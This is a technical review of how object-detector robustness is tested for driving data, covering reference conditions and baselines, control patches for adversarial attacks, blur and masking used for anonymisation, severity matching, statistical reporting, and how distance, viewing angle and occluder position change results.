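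*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for driving data that runs a detector on a low-resolution frame, then works out where an undetected object would change the vehicle's braking. The system processes only those regions, and the detections behind the current decision, at higher resolution.

Running the detector on crops works only if it gives the same answer in a crop as in the whole frame, which it generally doesn't. The crops are cut along the detector's stride grid. With a total stride of 32, for example, a crop may start at column 512 but not at 517. If a crop's border cuts a detected box that could matter for braking, the detector runs again on a larger crop.

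On nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Argoverse-HD, the system chose the same braking action as a full pass at 960 pixels on 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using 22% to 27% of the pixels. When the researchers simulated crops that matched the full pass perfectly and covered every relevant region, agreement rose to between 99.7% and 99.9%, so imperfect crops account for most of the remaining disagreement. The researchers measured agreement against the detector's own output on the whole frame rather than annotated objects, so a pedestrian whom the detector misses in both the crop and the full frame counts as agreement.

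## What the results are compared with

A recall of 60% on blurred images can be good or bad, depending on the comparison. Papers on detection use the word "baseline" for at least three kinds of comparison. It can mean the reference condition, usually the clean version of the same images. It can mean a baseline manipulation, a simple crop, mask or blur that is compared with a more elaborate one, such as simulated dirt or computer-generated faces. It can also mean the untreated model, a detector without the extra training or defence that the paper proposes.

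Suppose one detector finds 90% of pedestrians in clean images and 60% in blurred versions of them, and a second detector, with extra training on blurred images, finds 85% and 75%. The second detector's 75% is 10 points below its own clean result, 15 points below the first detector's clean result and 15 points above the first detector's blurred result. An abstract could describe any of these differences as the change from the baseline. The 10-point drop measures how much blur reduces the second detector's detection rate, the 15-point gain measures how much the extra training helps on blurred images, and the 15-point drop combines the effects of blur and training.

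A baseline manipulation, such as plain blur, provides a second comparison. Suppose an untreated detector's recall is 90% on clean images, 60% with plain blur and 50% with simulated lens dirt. The dirt lowers recall by 40 points compared with clean images, but by only 10 compared with blur. At most those 10 points can come from the realism of the dirt, and only if the blur and the dirt are equally strong.

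### Six reference conditions

| Reference condition | What the difference from it measures |
|---|---|
| Clean image | everything the test did to the image, side effects included |
| Clean image, resized and saved in the same way | the corruption alone |
| Control patch of the same size in the same place | the pattern, apart from the area it hides |
| Same mask at random positions on the object | the importance of the hidden part |
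| People looking at the corrupted images | what the detector misses and people still find |
| Only the objects that remain visible | errors on objects that a detector could have found |

The clean image is the natural first comparison because the scene stays the same, so researchers can track each pedestrian. If recall falls from 900 to 850 out of 1,000 people, the detector may have lost 50 people, or lost 80 and found 30 that it had missed before. Recall is the same in both cases, but the detector is less stable in the second.

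Some studies replace the annotations with the detector's own output on the clean images. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) did this with a network that estimates people's poses. They point out that the score measures how well the altered images preserve the network's original output, not whether that output was correct. A person whom the network misses in both versions does not lower the score.

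A test program typically opens a compressed photograph, corrupts it, perhaps resizes it, and compresses it again. Running the clean images through every step except the corruption is an easy control that shows how much the other steps lower the detector's score. This matters most for mild corruptions, where a loss of one or two points could come entirely from the second compression, but it also matters for crops that the test enlarges.

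Masking random positions on the body helps separate the effect of hiding a particular part from the effect of hiding any part. If a grey rectangle over the head removes 120 detections per 1,000 pedestrians, and the same rectangle at random places on the body removes 60 on average, about half of the loss is specific to the head. The random positions have to be on the body because most rectangles placed at random in the whole frame would not cover the pedestrian, and the head would seem more important than it is.

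Human performance shows whether a corrupted image still contains enough information to find the object. The comparison is fair only if people see the whole frame for a limited time, without a hint about where to look. CURE-TSD's designers set the severity levels of its sign videos by eye, which takes some account of human perception but doesn't measure how often people detect the signs. Human performance also isn't an upper limit for machines. Buettner and colleagues leave faces smaller than 8 by 8 pixels unblurred by default, partly because people can't recognise unfamiliar faces at such sizes, but they warn that machines may still recognise them.

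The last reference condition concerns objects that are no longer visible once the image is altered. Annotators usually draw their boxes on clean images, and a corruption test keeps those boxes, so a label can mark an object that nobody could find in the blurred image. *BMD-45* (2026) and *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), which present collections of traffic-camera images, completed all labelling before blurring faces and number plates. *BMD-45* cites accurate labelling of small objects as a reason.

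In a hypothetical test, a mask completely hides 200 of 1,000 pedestrians. The detector finds 900 people in the clean images and 690 in the masked ones, an apparent loss of 210. Among the 800 people who remain visible, it finds 720 before masking and 690 after, so a better detector could have avoided only 30 of the 210 losses. The other 180 still matter for safety, so testers should publish both figures. They should also use the mask's geometry to determine which objects count as visible, because excluding whatever the detector missed would give any detector a perfect score.

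### Control patches

Research on adversarial patterns shows most clearly why a control patch is useful, because a patch optimised against a detector also hides part of the scene. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) put translucent patches on a camera lens and filmed a screen showing driving videos. They used the YOLOv5 detector with a confidence threshold of 0.4. They optimised one patch to hide stop signs while leaving other objects detectable, and compared it with randomly arranged shapes and with plain red and cyan films over the whole lens.

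| Patch on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| Random shapes | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

In the table, the 42.27% for stop signs is the share of objects that the detector no longer reported, compared with its own output on the same videos without a patch, but the paper's introduction describes it as a fall in average precision (AP). In a separate test on digital images, AP for stop signs did fall, from 95.17% to 52.7%. That drop of 42.47 points is close to 42.27% by coincidence, since the two figures measure different things.

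With the optimised patch, the detector loses 21.5% of the objects other than stop signs. With random shapes it loses 19.3%, so any similar obstruction would cause about nine tenths of the loss (19.27 / 21.54), and the optimised pattern adds only 2.3 points. For stop signs, random shapes account for about half of the loss, and the pattern adds 21.7 points.

The split is approximate because the random patch has the same number of shapes in different places, so it may cover more or less of the important part of the scene. Testing several random patches would have shown how much this matters. The red and cyan films cover the whole lens, so they aren't controls for the pattern, but they do show that the optimised patch isn't unusually destructive. Unlike the random shapes, which harm detection of stop signs and other objects about equally, the optimised patch harms detection of stop signs more.

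Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, built the control into their measure. For each image $i$, they counted the detections $a_i$ with the adversarial patch and $w_i$ with a white patch of the same size in the same place, and averaged the relative loss over $N$ images:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{a_i}{w_i}\right)$$

The comparison leaves out objects hidden by both patches. Applying the same idea to the totals of Zolfi and colleagues, with the random shapes as the control, lowers the success rate from 42% to 27% (1 − 57.7/79.4) for stop signs and from 22% to 3% for other objects. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also tried other plain colours in place of white and found no significant difference.

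The maximum in the formula turns every negative value into zero, so random changes can only raise the success rate. If the white patch leaves 10 detections in each of two images, and a harmless patch leaves 9 in one and 11 in the other, the average number of detections is the same but the success rate is 5%. The measure also counts detections without checking whether they are correct.

A control patch can also show that obstruction alone accounts for almost none of the drop in confidence. McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser (2020), in *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples*, compared an optimised patch with random noise of the same size. On the 32 images used to develop the patch, the noise changed YOLOv3's average confidence in the person from 0.904 to 0.901, while the optimised patch reduced it to 0.189. On three other images, the noise raised confidence slightly, from 0.978 to 0.989,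 and the optimised patch reduced it to 0.297. Confidence was 0.801 higher with the optimised patch along the edge of the image than with the patch in the interior, so a control patch in a corner would be a poor comparison for a patch next to the person.

### Blur as a simple defence

McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser then used blur as a remedy, smoothing the images with a 3-by-3-pixel Gaussian kernel (σ less than 1). On the 32 development images, confidence with the optimised patch rose from 0.189 to 0.817. Confidence on clean images stayed at 0.904.

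A defence that restores detection under attack may harm it on clean images, so a fair test needs both clean and attacked images, each with and without the defence. Blur is a useful baseline because a more complicated defence should at least beat a filter that takes one line of code. The evidence for this particular filter is weak, because the researchers tested it on few images and had not optimised the patch to survive blurring.

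### Blur and black-out as anonymisation

Blurring and masking are also used to comply with privacy law, which requires companies that record street scenes to protect the people in them. The simplest methods are to blur faces or paint over them. Researchers who propose more elaborate methods, such as replacing each face with a synthetic one, use these two as baselines.

Most of the anonymisation experiments alter the training images and test on the originals, whereas a corruption test alters the test images. *DeepPrivacy2* (2022) separates training on anonymised images from the opposite case, in which a detector trained on ordinary images is run on anonymised ones. Only the second case measures how much worse a trained detector performs when its input is blurred.

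Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, ran the first kind of experiment on two driving datasets and on COCO. They blurred faces or whole bodies with a nominal σ of 7 pixels, filled them with grey, or replaced them with synthetic ones. These are the average scores for people over three training runs, always on unaltered test images:

| Training images | Cityscapes, AP | BDD100K, AP | COCO, AP |
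|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 32.0 | 55.7 |
| Faces blurred | 34.9 | 31.7 | 50.3 |
| Faces grey | 34.9 | 31.4 | 49.9 |
| Faces synthetic | 35.0 | 31.6 | 54.3 |
| Bodies blurred | 2.1 | 0.5 | 17.8 |
| Bodies grey | 0.7 | 0.0 | 17.4 |
| Bodies synthetic | 20.3 | 12.8 | 24.0 |

The driving scores are for pixel-accurate outlines and the COCO scores for boxes, so only comparisons within a column are safe.

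Blurring faces did little harm on the driving datasets, probably because few faces were visible. An automatic face detector found a face for 25% of the people in Cityscapes and 7% in BDD100K, compared with 64% in COCO. The paper describes the differences on the driving data as insignificant, but the 0.6-point loss from grey faces on BDD100K may still be real, since it is about six times the reported standard error.

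The networks whose performance collapsed after body blurring were trained almost only on blurred people and then tested on sharp ones. The collapse therefore does not show that detectors cannot find blurred people in camera images. Hukkelås and Lindseth suspect that, in the COCO face experiment, the network learned to treat the blur itself as a sign of a person, and the same explanation fits the body results.

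In *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zwick, Klemp and colleagues (2024) report a contradictory result. They also anonymised the Cityscapes training images and tested on the originals, using a network that assigns each pixel to a class. With blurred bodies, the overlap between predicted and true person pixels rose from 0.836 to 0.898. With masked bodies, it fell to 0.006. Their network and task differ from those of Hukkelås and Lindseth, and they do not give the width of their blur. A weak blur would explain why the overlap did not fall, but not why it rose.

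The model trained on the original images may be a poor baseline. Its overlap for riders was only 0.443, against 0.69 after training with blur and 0.56 to 0.59 after training with two kinds of synthetic bodies. Three such different alterations are unlikely to all make riders easier to learn. An unusually poor training run on the original images would better explain these scores. Repeated runs could have settled the question, but the paper gives only one score for each method.

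Mirlach, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *R-LiViT*, did repeat their runs. They blurred 5,122 faces, number plates and other identifying marks by hand in images from a roadside camera, then trained three detectors on the original and the blurred images, three times each. AP for people on the original test images was as follows, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Detector | Trained on originals | Trained on blurred images |
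|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.65 ± 0.12 | 37.55 ± 0.08 |
| YOLOv8 | 34.59 ± 0.17 | 34.67 ± 0.20 |
| RT-DETR | 31.88 ± 0.99 | 31.29 ± 0.21 |

They found no significant difference, but the three rows support that conclusion to very different degrees. For Faster R-CNN, a 95% interval calculated from these figures runs from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of about 0.1, which nearly rules out a meaningful loss. For RT-DETR, the interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of nearly 2, which is too wide to rule out much. The camera was also 4.5 metres above the ground and most people were far away, so their faces were already small.

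Synthetic heads look better when they are compared with a stronger blur, so the comparison is fair only if both methods protect privacy equally well. Buettner and colleagues blur each head with a σ of 0.3 times the longer side of the blurred region, or 30 pixels for a region 100 pixels long. On their own recordings, the pose network scored 54.1% with this blur and 79.6% with synthetic heads. A weaker blur would probably have narrowed the gap, but it would also have protected people less. With a σ of only 4% of the crop's side, a face-recognition program still matched about half of the blurred faces to the right original.

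### When the clean images are already blurred

Anonymisation also affects the reference condition, because some public driving images already had blurred faces and plates before testing. Buettner and colleagues list nuScenes, A2D2 and Argoverse 2 as examples, and *BMD-45* also names Cityscapes, Waymo Open and Mapillary. The clean clips in *DRIVE-C* have blurred faces and plates too. However, Hukkelås and Lindseth evidently had a version of Cityscapes with visible faces, since they found and blurred the faces themselves. The actual files are therefore worth checking.

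When a test blurs such an image again, the squares of the two blur widths (σ) add. A face already blurred with a σ of 6 pixels ends up at about 6.3 if the test adds a σ of 2, while the rest of the body goes from sharp to 2. Because the test barely changes the face, the measured loss leaves out most of what facial detail contributed to detection. The face results on Cityscapes and BDD100K suggest that this contribution is small for distant pedestrians. It could be larger for people close to the vehicle, whose faces take up more pixels.

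### Matching one severity with another

A claim that masks do more harm than blur, or the reverse, depends on how much of each the researchers applied. Recent studies cover very different ranges:

| Study | Blur | Hidden area | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards | Gaussian, σ 1 to 8 pixels; motion, 3 to 25 pixels | 5% to 60% | five equal steps |
| *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* | motion, 15 to 34 pixels | two to four ellipses | random for each image |
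| *DRIVE-C* | normalised value, 0.08 to 0.75 | normalised value, 0.08 to 0.75 | five unequal steps |
| Jakab and colleagues | Gaussian, σ 1 to 3 pixels | – | three |
| Gilroy and colleagues | – | 0% to 99% of the body | ten bands |

The first row comes from *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026). That study used CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to judge whether road scenes were hazardous. Its middle level, 3 out of 5, has a σ of 4.5 pixels and a hidden share of 32.5%. Motion blur at that level is 14 pixels long, slightly weaker than the mildest motion blur in the second row.

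Different kinds of blur are the easiest to match, because MTF50 applies to all of them. Equating the MTF50 of a motion blur of $k$ pixels, $0.60/k$, with that of a Gaussian, $0.187/\sigma$, gives

$$\sigma\approx 0.31\,k$$

Richards's motion blur of 3 to 25 pixels then corresponds to a σ of about 0.9 to 7.8, almost the same range as the Gaussian blur, which makes their comparison fairer than most. Motion blur reversed the network's decision in 24.2% of cases and Gaussian blur in 16.2%.

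The effect of a blur depends on the size of the object, so σ divided by the object's height in pixels is a more informative measure of severity than σ alone. The ratio is 0.08 both for a pedestrian 100 pixels tall blurred with a σ of 8 and for one 25 pixels tall blurred with a σ of 2.

"30% occlusion" can mean that a mask covers 30% of the frame or 30% of each object. A single block over 30% of the frame hides some small pedestrians completely and leaves most of the others untouched. If pedestrians are evenly spread, recall can't be much above 70%. Hiding 30% of every pedestrian may lower recall far less, as the results of Gilroy and colleagues suggest.

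Blur and masks have no common physical unit, and pixel change is a poor predictor of lost detections, so it is better to match them by their effect on detection. Researchers could find the blur width and the share hidden by a mask that each reduce recall by 10 points for people or a reference detector, then test other detectors at those two settings. The reference detector can't be included in that comparison because its losses from blur and masking are equal by design.

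Comparing methods only by their total errors can miss that they cause opposite kinds of error. In Richards's test, masks reversed 17.8% of the verdicts and Gaussian blur reversed 16.2%. Most of the reversals under blur (13.5 points) were hazards that the network no longer recognised, while most of those under masks (15.3 points) were new false alarms. The network was CLIP, which is not a pedestrian detector, so these proportions may not carry over to one.

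The simplest solution is to publish recall as a curve against blur width or the share of the object that is hidden, instead of using levels. Readers can then compare two studies wherever their ranges overlap.

### What to report

A sound comparison includes the detector, its training images, the confidence threshold and whether that threshold stayed the same across conditions. It describes the corruption in physical terms (σ and kernel size in pixels, or the hidden share of each object and the fill value) and includes the objects' height in pixels. It also identifies the reference condition and whether the reference images were already blurred, shrunk or compressed. Misses and false alarms are listed separately for each severity.

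A study that involves training needs more than one run per method. Pavlitskaya and colleagues repeated an experiment with ten random seeds, the starting values for random choices, and the success rate varied by up to 3.75%. In their main comparison, varying the patch's position within each training batch raised the average over five runs from 72.1% to 73.5%. If 3.75% is the difference between the best and worst of the ten runs, the 1.4-point gain is suggestive but could still be due to chance.

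Papers also need to define "±". Mirlach and colleagues give the standard deviation between runs, while Hukkelås and Lindseth give the standard error of the mean. With three runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √3, so the number after "±" is 42% smaller for the same spread.

Repeating an experiment with different random seeds does not measure the uncertainty from having a limited number of images. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, one network answered 35.3% of 1,117 questions correctly with clean images and between 36.3% and 37.7% under each of four corruptions. The 95% interval around the clean score is about ±2.8 points, so the apparent improvement may well be due to chance. Asking the same questions without images would have shown how much of the score depended on them.

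Tracking the same objects in both versions narrows the interval. The detector that lost 80 of 1,000 pedestrians and found 30 new ones had a net loss of 5 points. Treating the two versions as separate samples gives an interval of about ±2.9 points, while counting only the pedestrians whose result changed gives about ±2.0. Both calculations assume that the pedestrians are independent, which is false if the same person appears in 50 successive frames. For video, the interval should come from resampling whole clips, and it will be wide if there are only a few clips, however many frames they contain.

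## How distance, angle and position change the result

A Gaussian blur with a σ of 3 pixels barely changes the image of a pedestrian close to the car, but it almost erases the legs of one further down the road. The effects of motion blur and pasted masks also vary with distance, and for signs the viewing angle matters too. Simple geometry shows how large these differences are, and that some common tests simulate situations no camera would record.

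### Pixel height

The simplest model of a camera is a pinhole, through which light from each point in the scene falls on a flat sensor. A person of height $H$ at distance $Z$ and the image of that person form similar triangles, so $h/f=H/Z$ and

$$h=\frac{fH}{Z}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $h$ is the pixel height. Doubling the distance halves the pixel height. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 340 pixels tall at 10 metres and 85 pixels tall at 40 metres.

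The table shows how blurring with σ = 3 affects two such people. As in the earlier example, each leg is assumed to be a tenth as wide as the person is tall, with a gap of the same width between the legs.

| Pixel height | Distance at $f$ = 2,000 | One cycle of leg and gap | Leg contrast left | Contrast of the whole body left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 18 m | 38 pixels | 88% | 99% |
| 40 | 85 m | 8 pixels | 6% | 84% |

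The blur would need a σ of about 14 for the nearer person's legs to lose as much contrast as the distant person's. Shrinking the frame before detection doesn't change this comparison, because it reduces the blur and the people by the same factor. If most people in a test set are far away, the average result mostly describes them.

### Braking distance

Feifel and colleagues used pixel height to decide which pedestrians matter most for safety. They calculated the distance needed for an emergency stop as

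$$d=d_s+d_v+\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}+v\,t$$

At a speed $v$ of 30 km/h and with a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.3, the car takes 11.8 metres to brake to a stop. It travels another 3.3 metres during the processing time $t$ of 0.4 seconds. The paper rounds these distances up to 12 and 4 metres, then adds a safety margin $d_s$ of 2 metres and the 4-metre distance $d_v$ from the rear axle to the front of the car. The total is 22 metres from the rear axle, so the pedestrian is 18 metres from the front bumper when the emergency stop begins and 2 metres from it when the car comes to rest.

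In Cityscapes images, a person 1.7 metres tall appears about 190 pixels high at this distance. The paper does not state the focal length, which comes from the camera's calibration. The camera sits between the rear axle and the bumper, so the focal length must be between roughly 2,000 and 2,460 pixels.

The 190-pixel limit applies only to this speed and a slippery road. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 45 metres, and an adult at that distance is about 90 pixels tall. At the same speed on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, it gives 27 metres and about 150 pixels. A test that treats everyone shorter than 190 pixels as background would leave out many people whom a faster car needs to detect.

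The limit is also based on an adult's height. A child 1.2 metres tall appears only 134 pixels tall at the distance where an adult appears 190 pixels tall, so a rule based on pixel height classes the child as farther away. A dataset with measured distances would avoid this error.

### Motion smear on a roadside sign

As a car drives straight ahead, roadside objects drift outwards in the image. A sign at a sideways distance $X$ from the camera's axis appears $x=fX/Z$ pixels from the image centre. The car's speed $v$ is the rate at which $Z$ shrinks, so the sign moves across the image at

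$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{fXv}{Z^2}$$

Multiplying this by the exposure time gives the length of the smear. With $f$ = 2,000 pixels, $X$ = 3 metres, a speed of 50 km/h and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the smear is $833/Z^2$ pixels, with $Z$ in metres. The table applies this formula to a sign 60 centimetres wide. Its contrast values are for the vertical digit strokes on a speed-limit sign, which repeat every 5 pixels when the sign is 30 pixels wide.

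| Distance | Sign width | Real smear | Digit contrast, real smear | Digit contrast, 8.3-pixel smear everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 120 pixels | 8.3 pixels | 74% | 74% |
| 20 m | 60 pixels | 2.1 pixels | 93% | 19% |
| 40 m | 30 pixels | 0.5 pixels | 98% | 17%, light and dark reversed |

A uniform blur of 8.3 pixels is correct for the sign at 10 metres but 16 times too strong for the one at 40 metres. It makes the distant digits unreadable, although real motion would leave them almost intact. A uniform blur of half a pixel suits the distant sign but leaves out nearly all the smear on the near one. The vision-language benchmark described earlier uses blurs of at least 15 pixels, which match this sign only at about 7.5 metres or closer.

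Someone standing directly ahead of the car is at $X = 0$, so forward driving doesn't smear their image sideways. If they cross the road at 1.4 metres per second, 10 metres away, their own movement smears their 340-pixel-tall figure by 2.8 pixels. Applying the same motion blur across the whole image therefore greatly overstates the smear on the pedestrian in most danger.

Uniform blur is a better model of what the camera records when the car turns. A turn of 20 degrees per second shifts the middle of the image by about 7 pixels in 10 milliseconds, however far away the objects are. A pothole that tips the camera shifts the image vertically in a similar way. In all these cases, the blur grows in proportion to the exposure time, which the camera usually lengthens in the dark.

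These are calculations, not measured detection losses. A researcher who has the distance for each pixel could smear each object according to its distance and compare the result with uniform blur.

### Oblique signs

A flat sign parallel to the image plane keeps its shape wherever it appears in the frame. If it turns on its post by an angle θ, its image narrows to roughly cos θ times its original width. At 60 degrees, a round sign 30 pixels across becomes an ellipse 15 pixels wide and 30 tall.

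When a sign is seen at an angle that halves its apparent width, the vertical strokes of its digits repeat every 2.5 pixels instead of every 5. A Gaussian blur with a σ of 1 then leaves 4% of their contrast instead of 45%. Reporting only the sign's height would hide this difference. Pedestrians are less affected, since a person seen from the side is narrower but not flat.

The viewing angle also matters when researchers paste something onto a sign. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, compared pasted adversarial patches with real ones. They photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, and then tried to reproduce the printed patch digitally on the photographs without one. They measured how far the corners of the digital patch were from those of the real one:

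| Way of fitting the patch to the sign | Corner error |
|---|---|
| Shift and scale | 1.72 |
| Affine (can also rotate and slant, but keeps parallel edges parallel) | 1.35 |
| Perspective (parallel edges can converge) | 1.13 |

The perspective method needs four reference points on the sign. The researchers found these points automatically from the outlines of 14,651 signs in real street photographs and corrected mistakes by hand. Triangular signs have only three such points, so the researchers used the affine method for them.

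Lighting mattered more than geometry. Hingun and colleagues adjusted the contrast and brightness of each patch to match the sign underneath. Without this adjustment, the patches reduced mean AP by a further 17 points for YOLOF and 15 for Faster R-CNN. Simplified test images can therefore make an attack look far more effective than it is. A small patch defeated Faster R-CNN in 73% of cases on copies of a standard sign image pasted onto street backgrounds, compared with 39% on the real signs with matched lighting.

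All these patches were adversarial, so the size of the error may not carry over to plain masks, but its cause probably does. A pure white rectangle on a shaded sign is brighter than snow would be in the same place, so its edges are stronger.

The patches also have a fixed physical size, so the share of a sign they hide depends on how large the sign is. US stop signs can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide. A 10-by-10-inch patch covers about 21% of the smallest, 9% of the middle size and 5% of the largest. A 48-inch sign can also have the same width in pixels as a 24-inch sign half as far away.

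### Occluders in front of the pedestrian

An object that hides a pedestrian is nearer to the camera, so it appears larger in the image than it would at the pedestrian's distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a post 10 centimetres wide and 10 metres away covers 20 pixels. A pedestrian 50 centimetres wide and 40 metres away covers 25 pixels, so the post can hide 80% of the person's width. Right in front of the pedestrian, the same post would cover 5 pixels and hide 20%. A test that pastes objects at the pedestrian's own scale will underestimate how much a thin object near the car can hide.

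*Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly hidden pedestrian in KITTI whose box height implied a distance of 20.8 metres. A network that estimates depth from a single image placed the nearest surface inside the box at 13.6 metres, because that surface belonged to the occluder. If both estimates are right, the occluder looks about 1.5 times as wide as it would at the pedestrian's distance.

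Near objects also move across the image faster than distant ones. Suppose the post is 1 metre to the side of the camera's axis and the pedestrian is 4 metres to the same side, so that they line up in the image. If the camera is moving forward at 50 km/h, the post moves outwards in the image at 278 pixels per second and the pedestrian at 69. After about 0.11 seconds, the post no longer covers any part of the pedestrian.

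A parked van could hide a pedestrian for much longer than a post at the same distance. In a test on single frames, the two may count as equally severe, but a vehicle that combines successive frames would detect the pedestrian again almost immediately after the post blocked the view.

### Results for large and small objects

Blur should harm small objects more, and most of the evidence supports this. Pathak and colleagues grouped the objects in COCO by size before pixelating the images. Detectors kept a larger share of their original score on objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels than on those of at most 32 by 32. This is to be expected, since eightfold pixelation leaves only 4 by 4 samples of an object 32 pixels across, compared with 12 by 12 for one 96 pixels across.

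Detectors performed very well on images with one or two objects and worse on those with more than three, but performance stopped falling at about ten. Crowded photographs tend to contain smaller objects, so object size may explain part of the decline.

The overlap between objects made hardly any difference to the share of the clean-image score that remained after pixelation. This is consistent with the finding that occlusion harms detection, because a half-hidden person can be harder to find in both the clean and pixelated images, leaving that share about the same.

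Differences in object size can make one dataset look much harder than another. About 42% of the objects in COCO are no larger than 32 by 32 pixels, compared with about 10% in ODinW-13, a collection of 13 specialised datasets. Under strong pixelation, detectors kept nearly twice the share of their clean-image score on ODinW-13 as on COCO. Stop signs were among the easiest COCO classes to detect in pixelated images, but they are often the main subject of the photograph, so this result is a poor guide to road scenes.

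For signs, the largest set of results comes from TS-1M, which Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled from existing datasets and public internet sources. It contains over a million cropped images of 454 types of sign. The researchers trained 19 networks to classify the signs, then tested them on the full test set and on crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. At a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign 60 centimetres wide drops below that size beyond 40 metres. Accuracy fell for all 19. These are six of them:

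| Network | Accuracy, all crops | Accuracy, crops below 30 × 30 pixels | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.3% | 93.1% | 2.2 |
| BLIP | 94.5% | 91.8% | 2.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 94.3% | 90.9% | 3.4 |
| ResNet50 | 92.6% | 87.7% | 4.9 |
| Vision Transformer | 92.4% | 86.2% | 6.2 |
| MAE | 91.6% | 83.3% | 8.3 |

ResNet50's error rate rises from 7.4% on the full test set to 12.3% on the small crops, and MAE's almost exactly doubles. The gap between small and large crops is wider than these differences, because the full test set includes the small crops. If they made up a quarter of it, for example, ResNet50 would score about 94.2% on the larger crops, 6.6 points above its result on the small ones.

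Rarer types of sign probably suffer more. ResNet50's F1 score (which combines precision and recall), averaged equally over all types of sign, fell from 0.857 to 0.755. That is about twice the fall in accuracy, which depends mostly on the common types. But some types may have only a few small crops, which would make this average less reliable.

CLIP, MAE and the plain Vision Transformer all process images with transformers of the same size, yet their losses range from 2.2 to 8.3 points, so the size and type of the backbone can't fully explain the differences. Zhao and colleagues credit CLIP's training on pairs of images and text, which may help it fill in missing visual detail. Its much larger training set may also help, although Pathak and colleagues found only a weak link between training data and robustness in the detectors they tested.

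The TS-1M results cover only classification, so they don't measure how many distant signs a vehicle would miss. The small and large crops also come from different cameras and may show different types of sign, so they differ in more than distance.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) found no clear disadvantage for small objects after adding ten strengths of artificial fog to videos of drones filmed from the ground. The thickest fog reduced the AP of a YOLOv5 detector trained on clear images by 96.0% for small drones (under 50 pixels), 98.3% for medium ones and 97.5% for large ones (90 pixels or more).

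The losses are so close to 100% that they can't differ much by drone size. Large drones still had the highest scores at eight of the ten fog levels, including all the thinner ones. After training on foggy images, the losses in the thickest fog also differ by size, at 86.8% for small drones and 76.9% for large ones. Those two figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that small drones were not disproportionately affected with either detector, though it calls the overall result on size inconclusive.

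Fog also differs from blur in a way that makes a smaller size effect plausible. It reduces contrast by the same factor for coarse and fine detail, so at a given density it doesn't single out the small parts of an object. In real fog, though, the factor depends on distance:

$$\text{contrast left}=e^{-\beta Z}$$

If the fog density β is 0.02 per metre, an object 20 metres away keeps 67% of its contrast, while one 80 metres away keeps 20%. This loss of contrast with distance is the main reason distant objects are harder to see in fog. The drone study did not reproduce it, because its artificial fog was thickest at the image centre and did not depend on the drones' true distance.

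The same study shows that enlarging small objects doesn't always help. The detector had trained on frames shrunk to 640 pixels. Running it at 1,280 pixels doubled the size of the drones, but its recall for small drones in clear images fell from 0.947 to 0.917. A detector learns to recognise objects at the sizes it saw in training, so running it at a higher resolution than it was trained on can make detection worse.

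### Separating distance from occlusion

Occluded pedestrians are often further away too, so it is hard to tell how much of a detection loss comes from the occlusion. Onyenweaku and colleagues report that occluded pedestrians in KITTI were 16.9 metres away on average, compared with 13.2 metres for fully visible ones. At those distances, the occluded pedestrians would be about 22% shorter in pixels. The YOLOv8 detector missed 27% of the largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of the visible ones.

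A 22% difference in height probably doesn't explain all of a miss rate nine times as high, but it could explain part of it. There is also a larger imbalance in distance that the averages don't show. Among the pedestrians that the detector found, 137 of the 420 visible ones were 5 to 10 metres away, compared with 10 of the 107 heavily occluded ones.

Comparing people within distance bands removes most of this problem. Take a hypothetical test with 100 visible and 100 occluded pedestrians:

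| Distance band | Visible, missed | Occluded, missed | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2% of 80 | 12% of 40 | 10 points |
| Far | 10% of 20 | 30% of 60 | 20 points |
| Both together | 3.6% of 100 | 22.8% of 100 | 19.2 points |

The combined difference is 19.2 points, but it would be 15 if both groups were evenly divided between the distance bands. The other 4.2 points arise because the occluded group is farther away overall. Occlusion also does more harm at long range, which the combined difference doesn't show.

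Onyenweaku and colleagues used distance bands of 5 to 10 metres, 10 to 20 metres and over 20 metres. Among all the pedestrians the detector found, a randomly chosen heavily occluded one is further away than a randomly chosen visible one in 62% of cases. Within each band, this falls to between 46% and 59%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers used the distance bands to check a method for recognising occlusion and did not publish miss rates for each band, so their data can't show how much of the gap between 27% and 3% would remain at equal distance. The nearest band also contains only ten heavily occluded people, too few for a reliable miss rate. In the middle band, a person 10 metres away is still twice as tall in pixels as one 20 metres away.

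Pasting a mask onto the same pedestrian avoids the problem because the distance stays the same. The mask still needs a realistic scale and appearance, and results should be reported separately for each range of pixel heights.

### Pedestrians whom the standard evaluation ignores

The "reasonable" subset of CityPersons has no direct criterion for distance. It excludes anyone less than 65% visible, however near, so missing such a person does not count as an error.

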